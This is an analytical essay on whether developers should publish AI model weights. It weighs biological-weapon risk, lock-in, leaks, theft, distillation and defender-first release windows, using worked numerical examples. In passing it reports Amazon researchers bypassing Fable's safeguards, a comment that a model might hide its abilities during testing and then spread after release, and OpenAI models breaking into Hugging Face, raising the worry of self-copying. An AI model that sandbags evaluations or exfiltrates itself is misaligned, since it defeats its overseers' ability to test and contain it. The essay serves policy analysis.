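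If the commenter is right, a developer that withholds only its largest model does less harm to research than one that withholds everything. Meta withheld only its largest model for two months in 2026. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, which it had distilled from Muse Spark, then still closed. But researchers can't use small models to study abilities that only the large one has.

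Most research that starts a year late still gets done, so keeping weights closed usually only delays it. The loss is permanent only if people needed the results before some event, such as the arrival of AI systems that nobody can control. Greenblatt's essay is about such a deadline.

### Deaths now against a later catastrophe

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the essay after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad for a developer to publish the weights of a model with that ability.

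He estimates that such releases would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which no model of this kind is open and the hosted ones have good safeguards. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a disaster. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks these open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average. To reach his total, the increase would have to be about a third of a point, or some of the pandemics would have to be deadlier than Covid. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many people would attempt such an attack with even slight competence.

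Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to economic output beyond what hosted access to the same model would add. He doubts they would. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider these releases harmful.

His answer changes because he expects much larger dangers later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With open weights, researchers outside the companies can fine-tune a model however they like, remove its refusals and study its internal workings, which may help them learn how to control stronger systems. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do. But they may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably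 bad. He guesses that the reduction in later risk outweighs the deaths from releasing weights.

That reduction could be tiny. A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so lowering the expected death toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, as many as would be lost to a year of such releases. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. If open weights instead raised the later risk by one part in 16,000, they would cause twice as many deaths as the direct estimate.

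Greenblatt does not advocate release. He writes that it would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and that campaigners could do more good elsewhere. He would consider it aggressive and unilateral for a company to publish such a model unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he advises people whose main worry is takeover not to campaign against these releases, because the releases are probably good from their point of view and open weights are popular enough to make the fight hard. He would rather they press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the dangers.

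He thinks open weights probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or copy themselves and keep running without human help. He is less certain about models that can speed up the development of new biological weapons. He also thinks the case for openness would be weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He guesses that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk of deaths by a factor of two or three, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk for models at this level of ability.

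Some comments dispute the benefits. If safety researchers hardly use the largest models, publishing one would cause most of the deaths but lead to few of the discoveries. A country such as North Korea, which probably couldn't train a leading model, might adapt a published one for weapons. A model might also hide its abilities during testing and then spread by itself after release. Another comment disputes the death toll. Terrorists already ignore many cheap ways to commit mass killings, so perhaps very few of them want to. Greenblatt replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his low probabilities.

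The figure of 100,000 deaths also compares having some open models of this kind with having none. Once one is available, a second with similar abilities would cause far fewer additional deaths and add far less to research. The argument therefore applies mainly to the first developer to reach a dangerous level, and later developers should use lower figures for both the deaths and the benefits.

### Whether closed models lead to lock-in

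Lock-in would mean that a few firms had gained so much control that releasing weights later became unlikely or no longer helped. In the AI Frontiers essay, Brooks argues that caution about open models could lead to this. By 2025, he writes, American firms were converging on publishing models that trail the frontier and keeping their best ones closed, citing uncertainty about risk. If that gap persists, Brooks foresees a "digital feudalism" in which every business and public agency that needs the best AI has to rent it from a handful of companies and can't inspect or adapt it.

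Brooks adds that regulation can widen the gap. A company that hosts its model can identify and block users, so it can comply with licensing, export controls and liability rules much more easily than a company whose weights are public. He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. He would, however, accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release.

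The July 2026 letter in defence of open weights, in the copy hosted by Microsoft, says organisations want to know that they won't be stuck with one provider or lose the knowledge they build up while using its model. If they hold the weights, they can keep their data and their adapted model when they change suppliers. The letter also predicts that open weights will increase competition in chips, cloud services and applications. Many of the signatories sell these things and would sell more if the models were free, which helps to explain the argument's popularity but doesn't refute it.

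In August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that called concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He too had a commercial interest, since Meta launched Muse Glimmer at the same time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a response from Aguirre, a critic who wants governments to pause advanced AI development. A pause that applied to all the leading firms would also stop them from pulling further ahead.

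An early lead might grow through the data that companies collect from users of the models they host. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes two prices for hosted access to Muse Spark 1.2. Customers who let Meta train future models on their requests and the answers paid 12.5 times less for input and about 21 times less for output. Such a large discount suggests that Meta values this data, which it doesn't get from people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. However, Meta limited the discounted version to 60 requests a minute, and nobody has shown that such data produces a lasting lead.

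Competition law, like open weights, can protect against concentration. It can prevent a dominant firm from buying its rivals or forcing customers to take several products together, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and waited until August 2024 for a ruling that the company had broken the law. The same delay in AI would cover several generations of models. Competition law also can't make training cheap, and the high cost of training is a large part of why so few firms train leading models.

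Closed firms also compete with one another. A customer who is unhappy with OpenAI can move to Anthropic or Google with some testing and rewriting. This protects customers fairly well if one company raises its prices, but not if all of them adopt a restriction or their government imposes one. Regulators could require the leading firms to serve everyone on equal terms, give researchers access or keep old versions running, but customers would then depend on the regulator's judgement as well as the firm's.

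A harder problem for supporters of open weights is that open models also depend on a few funders. Brooks concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to build open models at the frontier. Firms willing to give them away may need profits from another business, and may stop after a time. Brookings notes that investors have put far less money into open-model companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's retreat and return show how quickly a funder can change its mind. The strongest open models come from a small number of Chinese developers, and Beijing is considering limits on publishing the most sensitive ones. Still, a funder that stops publishing leaves its earlier models in circulation, while a hosted supplier can change the terms for existing customers.

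Lock-in is still only a prediction, and recent experience is some evidence against it. Most leading American developers have kept their best weights closed, yet open models are only months behind, and OpenAI and Meta have both gone back to publishing. One developer's decision to withhold a model is unlikely to close the market permanently unless nobody else would publish anything comparable. But the effects of many such decisions can add up. If every developer decides that its own model makes no difference to concentration, nobody publishes. Anyone who counts the cumulative risk of many releases should also count the cumulative effect of withholding.

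### Weights that nobody can withdraw

The permanence of published weights protects law-abiding users from losing a tool they rely on. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is an example of that risk.

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is for selected defenders. On 12 June the company switched both off for everyone because of the US export order. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed online, so customers could fall back on those.

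The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Those models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and some from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order took a useful product away from its customers and left the ability that had caused the alarm widely available.

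The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often than before. Customers who had built on the original Fable could not keep using that version.

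Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that the government could not undo the damage from the episode by lifting the controls. Customers had learned that it might be unwise to rely on leading American models for anything essential, at least without an alternative. This view was strongest in Europe, but many more American companies had begun to talk about open models too. The most capable open models were Chinese, so a Western company that chose one risked harm to its reputation and a possible US ban. Withdrawing a hosted model can therefore have lasting effects, even though it is supposed to be the reversible option.

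Because downloaded weights cannot be recalled, they protect law-abiding users from their suppliers better than from their governments. A hospital that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would have noticed nothing on 12 June, and nobody could have added a filter without its consent, though it would have had to maintain the machines and install any fixes itself. But a government could forbid the hospital to use the model, and the hospital would probably obey.

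Open weights can provide this insurance even if they are some months behind the newest. A hospital can use a hosted model every day and keep an older open one in reserve. Once a good open model exists, publishing another adds little to the hospital's security unless the new one is much better, easier to run or from a more trusted source. Muse Spark Open may be easier to run and come from a more trusted source. Meta says it runs on Apple's desktop computers, and it gives customers who are wary of Chinese models an American alternative.

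The benefits of openness in the base example, 10 in the first year and 20 later, already include the value of permanence. If those figures are too low, raising them would correct the estimate, but adding permanence separately would count it twice.

### How likely later publication has to be

Suppose there is a chance n that the developer never publishes a model that its tests have shown to be safe. If the model is dangerous, it stays closed anyway, so waiting is worth:

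0.8 × 20 × (1 − n) = 16 − 16n

Publishing now is worth 10, so waiting is better only if n is below 0.375. If the harm is unlikely but enormous, with a 2% chance of danger and a loss of 1,000, the limit rises to 0.49.

Late publication can also be less useful, and the two problems compound. If the developer is 80% likely to publish a safe model, waiting is worth 12.8. If publication is certain but its benefits have shrunk from 20 to 15, waiting is worth 12. With both problems, waiting is worth 9.6, slightly less than publishing now.

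A rival makes the condition stricter. Let q again be the chance that somebody else publishes an equally capable open model after the first year, and suppose that it does not depend on what the developer does. If the developer never opens a safe model, the rival's release supplies the later benefits instead. If the model is dangerous, the rival's release does the damage. The value of waiting is then:

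16 × (1 − n) × (1 − q)

| Chance that a safe model is never opened | Value of waiting, no rival | Value of waiting, 25% chance of a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 12 |
| 10% | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| 25% | 12 | 9 |
| 37.5% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 4.8 |

A 25% chance of either problem leaves waiting ahead, but a 25% chance of both makes publishing now slightly better.

Lock-in would further reduce the value of waiting. Even with no rival and certain publication, waiting is ahead by only 6, and that lead would disappear if waiting added a 10% chance of a lasting concentration whose harm to society was 60. A one-year delay by one developer will rarely raise the chance by 10 percentage points.

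On these numbers, society loses less if a developer publishes a possibly dangerous model now than if it waits and never publishes. It would still be strange to publish the model now because its developer probably won't publish it after it has proved safe. A developer that can make later publication more likely, for instance by committing in advance to a date or a test result, can recover most of the value of waiting without the risk of publishing now.

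## Allowing for leaks, theft and many holders

A developer that waits has to keep the weights secure in the meantime. It can reverse its decision to withhold them only while it controls every copy or can trust everyone else who has one. A leak is as permanent as a release, but the developer doesn't choose when it happens, and it may come before testing is finished.

### Two models that got out

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta let approved researchers download them, so it could choose who received a copy but not what they did with it. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public,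 according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", because any malicious actor who looked for it could get it, but it was still relatively closed to the general public.

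Meta then tried to get copies removed. Futurism reported that the head of Hugging Face said Meta was filing takedown requests. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading the weights, and GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, most of them copies of the first. This made LLaMA harder to find but did not remove the files people already had.

On 6 June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they accepted that open models can help research and competition. But they said Meta should have expected the weights to spread and did not seem to have assessed the consequences. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model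 on Meta's servers instead. They added that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had not yet trained LLaMA to follow or refuse instructions, so people who obtained the leaked weights had no refusal training to remove.

Six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed many commercial uses. Its executives had disagreed about the release. Fortune (2024) reported that some expected outsiders to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Others doubted that customers would ever pay for something they were used to getting free, and worried about Meta's legal position if somebody used the model for hacking. According to Nolan, the open releases that followed gave Meta influence over how other developers built AI, though its rivals earned more by selling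 access.

The leak therefore did not deter Meta from releasing weights openly, and it may have shown the company how much interest there was. But Llama 2 was a new model, and Meta had time to train a version of it to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. Businesses could also use it legally, whereas Meta had licensed the original LLaMA only for non-commercial research.

The second leak involved the French company Mistral. Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried it found that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it did at least as well as Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that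 an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy's source. Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, and did not ask the site to remove the file.

Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was old and the company published similar ones anyway. If the model had been dangerous, knowing whose copy had leaked would have helped Mistral punish the leaker but not recover the weights. The copy came from a customer Mistral trusted, and LLaMA probably leaked through someone Meta had approved. In both cases the developer had lost control of the weights before the leak, when it let outsiders hold copies.

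### What has happened since

No developer appears to have confirmed a leak or theft of closed weights in 2025 or 2026, and the known incidents of those years were less serious. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Unauthorised use is serious, but a developer can end it by closing the account, whereas it can't cut off someone who has a copy of the weights.

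OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) reported. No weights are known to have been stolen, but the break-in suggests a new kind of insider, since a developer may have to guard against its own model copying itself out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes this among the risks that security should cover.

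The lack of confirmed cases is good evidence against public leaks, because somebody usually notices when a strong new model appears on a message board. It is poor evidence against spying, because a state that had copied a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed about thirty experts for a study of how to protect weights. Many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

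### Secret theft, public leak and planned release

Weights can leave a developer's control with very different results:

| | Secret theft | Public leak | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains the model | The thief, and anyone the thief chooses | Anyone willing to use an illicit copy | Everyone, including businesses and hospitals |
| Whether defenders know | Often not | Usually within days | In advance, if the developer warns them |
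| Which version gets out | Whichever one the thief reaches | Whichever one the leaker has | The one the developer prepared |
| Documentation | Perhaps some internal papers | Little or none | Test results and instructions, if the developer supplies them |
| Who chooses the date | The thief | The leaker | The developer |

The version matters because many of a closed model's protections are not in its weights. A thief who took Anthropic's Fable, for instance, would not get the screening that Anthropic's service applies to requests. A developer that plans to publish can first filter the training data or train the model further, as Meta did during the ten weeks before it opened Muse Spark.

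A secret theft puts the model in fewer hands than a public leak, but defenders can't prepare for attacks that use a model they don't know has been stolen. A public leak is worse if the main fear is criminals or terrorists, since a spy agency has little reason to share its copy with them. If the main fear is a hostile government, a secret theft may do most of the harm that a release would. Amodei worries mainly about hostile governments. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he argues that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service.

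### What the risk of a leak does to the example

In the base example, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting a year is worth 16. Suppose there is a chance L that the weights leak publicly while the developer is keeping them closed. If the model is dangerous, the leak causes the full loss of 100. It brings none of the benefits of openness, because law-abiding users stay away from an illicit copy. If the model is safe, the leak does no harm and the developer publishes after a year as planned. Waiting is then worth:

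0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 × L = 16 − 20L

Waiting loses its advantage if L exceeds 0.30. The limit for a rival's release was slightly higher, at 0.375, because a rival's open model still brings the later benefits of openness. If the harm is unlikely but enormous (a 2% chance of danger and a loss of 1,000), the limit for a leak rises to 0.48.

The limit also depends on the other ways waiting can go wrong. If there is a 25% chance that the developer never publishes a safe model, waiting is worth 12 before allowing for leaks, and a 10% chance of a leak is enough to cancel its advantage.

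L is the chance of a leak over the whole time the model could do harm, not just in the first year. If the tests show that the model is dangerous, the developer has to guard it for that long. A 5% chance of a leak each year adds up to 30% in about seven years, and a 10% chance does so in under four. Defences may improve before then and reduce the loss. The developer could also end the risk by deleting a dangerous model, but few companies would delete one that customers pay to use.

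### "It will leak anyway, so publish"

In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that the risk of theft was a reason for openness. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make it harder. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* summarises his conclusion that keeping models closed would disadvantage smaller organisations and America's allies without keeping the models from China.

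Even if he is right that a capable state will probably steal the weights, it still matters how much of the harm from publication would follow from the theft. The next table gives the value of waiting under three assumptions about how large the loss would be if the model is dangerous and the weights get out. Publishing now is worth 10 in each case.

| Chance that the weights get out | Loss of 100 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 30 |
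|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 14 | 15 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 10 | 13 | 14.2 |
| 60% | 4 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 100% | −4 | 6 | 10 |

If theft is very likely and would do as much harm as a release, Zuckerberg's argument succeeds and the developer should publish. But if theft would only give one government a secret copy, and that would do 30% as much harm as a release, waiting is no worse than publishing even when theft is certain.

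For a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, the share could be much lower than 30%. The danger depends mainly on how many people have access, and a spy agency that keeps its copy to itself adds few people.

The argument also depends on a forecast that the developer can change, since a company that thinks its weights are easy to steal can improve its security instead of publishing them. Governments are acting as if theft were preventable. Cheung and Wang report, for instance, that Chinese officials have raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

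An actual leak is a much better reason to publish a model's weights than the prediction that they will leak. Once the weights are on file-sharing networks, attackers have them, and an official release mainly helps people who had avoided the illicit copy. The developer can also include instructions and warn defenders when it releases the weights. But if a company announced a policy of publishing any model that leaked, employees who favoured openness would have a reason to leak the next one.

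### How well developers guard their weights

The chance of a leak depends on who is trying to get the weights and how well the developer protects them. RAND defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop:

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Extra checks when staff log in |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
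| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on an isolated network, except those in use for customers |

SL3 is the first level that addresses the threat from insiders. Its restriction on copying is also relevant to the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, because a researcher or customer who can use a model only through a controlled interface has no file to post.

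In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A smaller number makes a leak less likely. If each person with a copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3% with 30 people and 63% with 1,000. Controlled interfaces make a small number more practical, because they let many other people work with a model without being able to copy it.

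METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to protect model weights in eleven companies' policies, but the companies' promises differ a good deal. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic planned to protect later, more capable models against theft by states, Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, and OpenAI had yet to write the standard it intended to set. The essay expressed doubt that any of the three was on track to stop states in time. These plans may have changed since.

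Outside estimates put developers below SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that no public statement confirmed this. Brundage et al. (2026) point out that outsiders lack reliable ways to check the companies' claims about safety and security. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5, the highest level, into a standard that companies can adopt.

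If these estimates are about right, a leading developer is fairly well protected against criminals and disgruntled staff but should not count on stopping a determined state. In the example, this makes a public leak fairly unlikely and a secret theft, which would do less harm, much more likely. Waiting to release the weights can still make sense despite both risks.

Better security can also reduce what a developer learns by waiting. A model that serves customers has to run on machines connected to the internet, so the isolation that SL5 requires is easiest for a model nobody uses, and the developer learns least from such a model.

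Guarding weights also achieves little if they give an attacker nothing new. METR's template drops the security requirement for a model less capable than an open-weight model already on the market.

A developer that guards its weights can still lose the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods and design ideas that improve AI systems. From 2012 to 2023, such ideas halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They can leak in a conversation or a conference talk, with no large file for anyone to notice. A rival that learns one gets closer to a comparable model but still has to pay for training.

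### Distillation as a partial leak

A competitor can use distillation to copy some of a hosted model's abilities, even if the weights are perfectly secure. The imitation may be good at the subjects the competitor asked about and weak elsewhere. The developer can limit how much each customer asks and close suspicious accounts, but this only stops further copying.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. The accusation followed fears that foreign developers had secretly trained on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers at the time, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so the accusation needs evidence from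 someone with less at stake.

The dates make it uncertain how much K3 could have learned from Fable. Because of the June suspension, the public could use Fable for a total of less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Distillation is still possible, because a model can learn a good deal from a small number of good examples, and older Claude models had been available for much longer.

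Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot did not copy everything, since K3 did much worse than the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests. But any abilities Moonshot did copy became permanently available when it published K3's weights. A developer can therefore keep its own weights secure and still have some of its model's abilities released by someone else.

In the example, distillation raises the chance that a rival will publish an equally capable model, and the limit for that chance is 37.5%. A weaker imitation would do less harm and leave more room for waiting. A developer can reduce the risk of distillation by restricting hosted access, but it then learns less from use, and customers lose some of the benefits.

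### When several developers could release

So far the risk has come from people who take or copy one developer's model. If several developers hold models with the same dangerous ability, they face what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer most optimistic about release decides for everyone. The more developers there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to be wrong.

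Suppose that releasing a certain model would have a value of −1. Each developer estimates this value honestly, but with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would mistakenly release the model 16% of the time. With five equally careful developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

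The paper compares this with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the prize is worth. A sensible bidder allows for this and offers less. A developer can likewise treat the fact that nine others with similar models have chosen not to publish as a sign that its own estimate may be too high. If each of the ten raised its threshold for release from zero to about 1.1, the chance of a mistaken release would fall back to 16%. If publication were really worth +1, the chance that at least one of them would release would still be more than 99%.

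This works only if the developers' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the other nine's decision to withhold is only weak evidence of danger. They may also be withholding for profit, in which case their decision is no evidence of danger.

The same arithmetic applies when we know only each holder's chance of releasing. Suppose ten independent developers each have a 5% chance of publishing within the year. The chance that none does is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

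Each of the ten developers faces a 37% risk from the other nine, just under the limit of 37.5%, so waiting is worth 10.1, compared with 10 for publishing now. If a developer's own weights also have a 5% chance of leaking, the value of waiting falls to about 9.5, and publishing looks slightly better. But if all ten act on these figures, society gets 10, when it could have had 16 if they had all waited for the tests.

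An average can hide which developers pose the most risk. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of publishing and a tenth has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one publishes is about 36%. Persuading the nine to be more cautious could lower that only to 30%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, allow for the curse in their own judgement, or defer to the group or to an institution that can decide for it. A government can be that institution for the companies under its control. China's Ministry of Commerce has already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang. If one authority decided for five of the ten developers, and was 5% likely to allow release, there would be six independent decisions instead of ten, and the chance of a release would fall from 40% to 26%.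 The chance would rise if the authority wanted its companies to publish.

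## Comparing how long withholding delays attackers and defenders

So far the numerical example has assumed that all attackers get the model on the same date. In practice, a spy agency may have a comparable model within months, while petty criminals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software have to wait until somebody publishes one. Whether withholding helps depends on how long it delays each group and what each would have done with the model. Commey set out a mathematical model of this comparison in July 2026 and later revised it.

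### Three groups and the time each needs

Commey starts with a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers search little, but their numbers grow as tools become cheap and easy to get. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried about this with GLM-5.2. The third group is defenders, which includes everyone who protects software and networks. Many of them have little money.

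A substitute counts only if it can do the specific task well enough. A model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to break into a network unaided.

Nobody knows when a group will find a substitute, so Commey treats the wait as random, with the same chance of success at every moment. Each group has a rate λ (lambda), and its average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

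The model then ranks release policies by their effect on society:

Welfare = discounted benefits − discounted harms − one-time cost

The benefits include privacy, competition and local control. The harms are misuse by opportunistic attackers and damage that grows with sophisticated attackers' advantage over defenders. The one-time cost covers expected losses from being unable to recall the weights. Later years count for less, discounted at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year.

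### Who loses more time

If a group has access from today onwards, its discounted access adds up to 1/ρ, or 2.86 years at the baseline rate. If it gets access only after a wait of T years, the total shrinks to e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over the random wait gives:

Discounted access without release = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises with λ, so withholding leaves sophisticated attackers with more discounted access than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates, attackers keep 73% of the access that release would have given them, and defenders keep 67%. Without discounting, attackers gain access an average of about four and a half months before defenders.

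This is only an average. At these rates, attackers find a substitute first 58% of the time, and defenders do so the other 42%.

### What release adds for each group

A government may care more about who will have the capability on a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release gives everyone the capability at once, so it makes a difference only to those who would still have been without it. If the capability is worth q to a group that has it, then:

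Capability added by release at time t = q × e^(−λt)

| Group | Rate λ | Chance of a substitute within a year | Release adds, at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Near 0 | Almost q |

Release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers here because defenders would otherwise have waited longer. But q can differ between the two groups. If the model is more than about 28% more useful for attack than for defence, release adds more for the attackers. In another case Commey gives, defenders already find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and attackers find them slowly (0.2), so release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

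Even at the baseline rates, the table doesn't show that release is better. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release, and a unit of capability may do more harm when attackers use it than good when defenders do. If a unit does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated attackers, the advantage to defenders is 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Opportunistic attackers would cancel that advantage if they did about a ninth as much harm per unit as sophisticated attackers. Any harm from losing the ability to recall the weights would be additional.

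A rate near zero for opportunistic attackers also assumes that nobody else will publish a comparable model, but for hacking, somebody usually already has. A comparable open model lowers all three figures by the same factor, so release matters less to everyone, but the same group still gains most from it.

The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less withholding hinders them and the stronger the case for release. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there is at most one tipping point, a rate of substitution below which controlled access is better and above which release is better. There may be no tipping point, because controlled access is better at every rate if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, and release is better at every rate if the benefits of openness are large enough. When a hostile state already has an equally capable model, withholding deprives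 defenders of the tool without taking anything from the state, so only the other kinds of harm can justify it.

### Whether chosen defenders finish in time

A defender-first window is meant to avoid this trade-off by giving selected defenders the model before anyone else. Early access protects people only after the defenders have found the flaws, fixed them and installed the fixes. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which they finish this work, λ the sophisticated attackers' rate as before, and w the length of the window in years.

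The window succeeds if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before it closes. At any moment t, the chance that neither side has finished is e^(−(μ+λ)t), and the defenders then finish at rate μ. Adding up these chances over the window gives:

Chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)w))

The first part is the chance that the defenders win a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that somebody wins before the window closes. With μ = 2, λ = 0.95 and a window of half a year, the defenders succeed about 52% of the time. Lengthening the window helps less and less, because even with no time limit they would succeed only 68% of the time. In Commey's most discouraging case, slow defenders (μ = 0.5) with a full year of exclusive access succeed 11% of the time against fast attackers (λ = 4).

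The evidence on μ is contradictory. It comes mainly from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Yet maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, but the proportion was no better by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of 629 patches. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the public ledger.

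The two-week average presumably covers only the flaws that someone has fixed. Flaws are now easy to find, but there are too few people to check reports and write patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Organisations with staff to work on their own code do much better. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

In the next table, the attackers' rate stays at 0.95 and the defenders' speed varies. The slowest speed applies if, by November, maintainers had known about the disclosed flaws for three months on average.

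| Defenders' speed | μ | Two-week window | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of flaws patched in three months | 0.53 | 2% | 19% | 28% |
| Example above | 2 | 7% | 52% | 64% |
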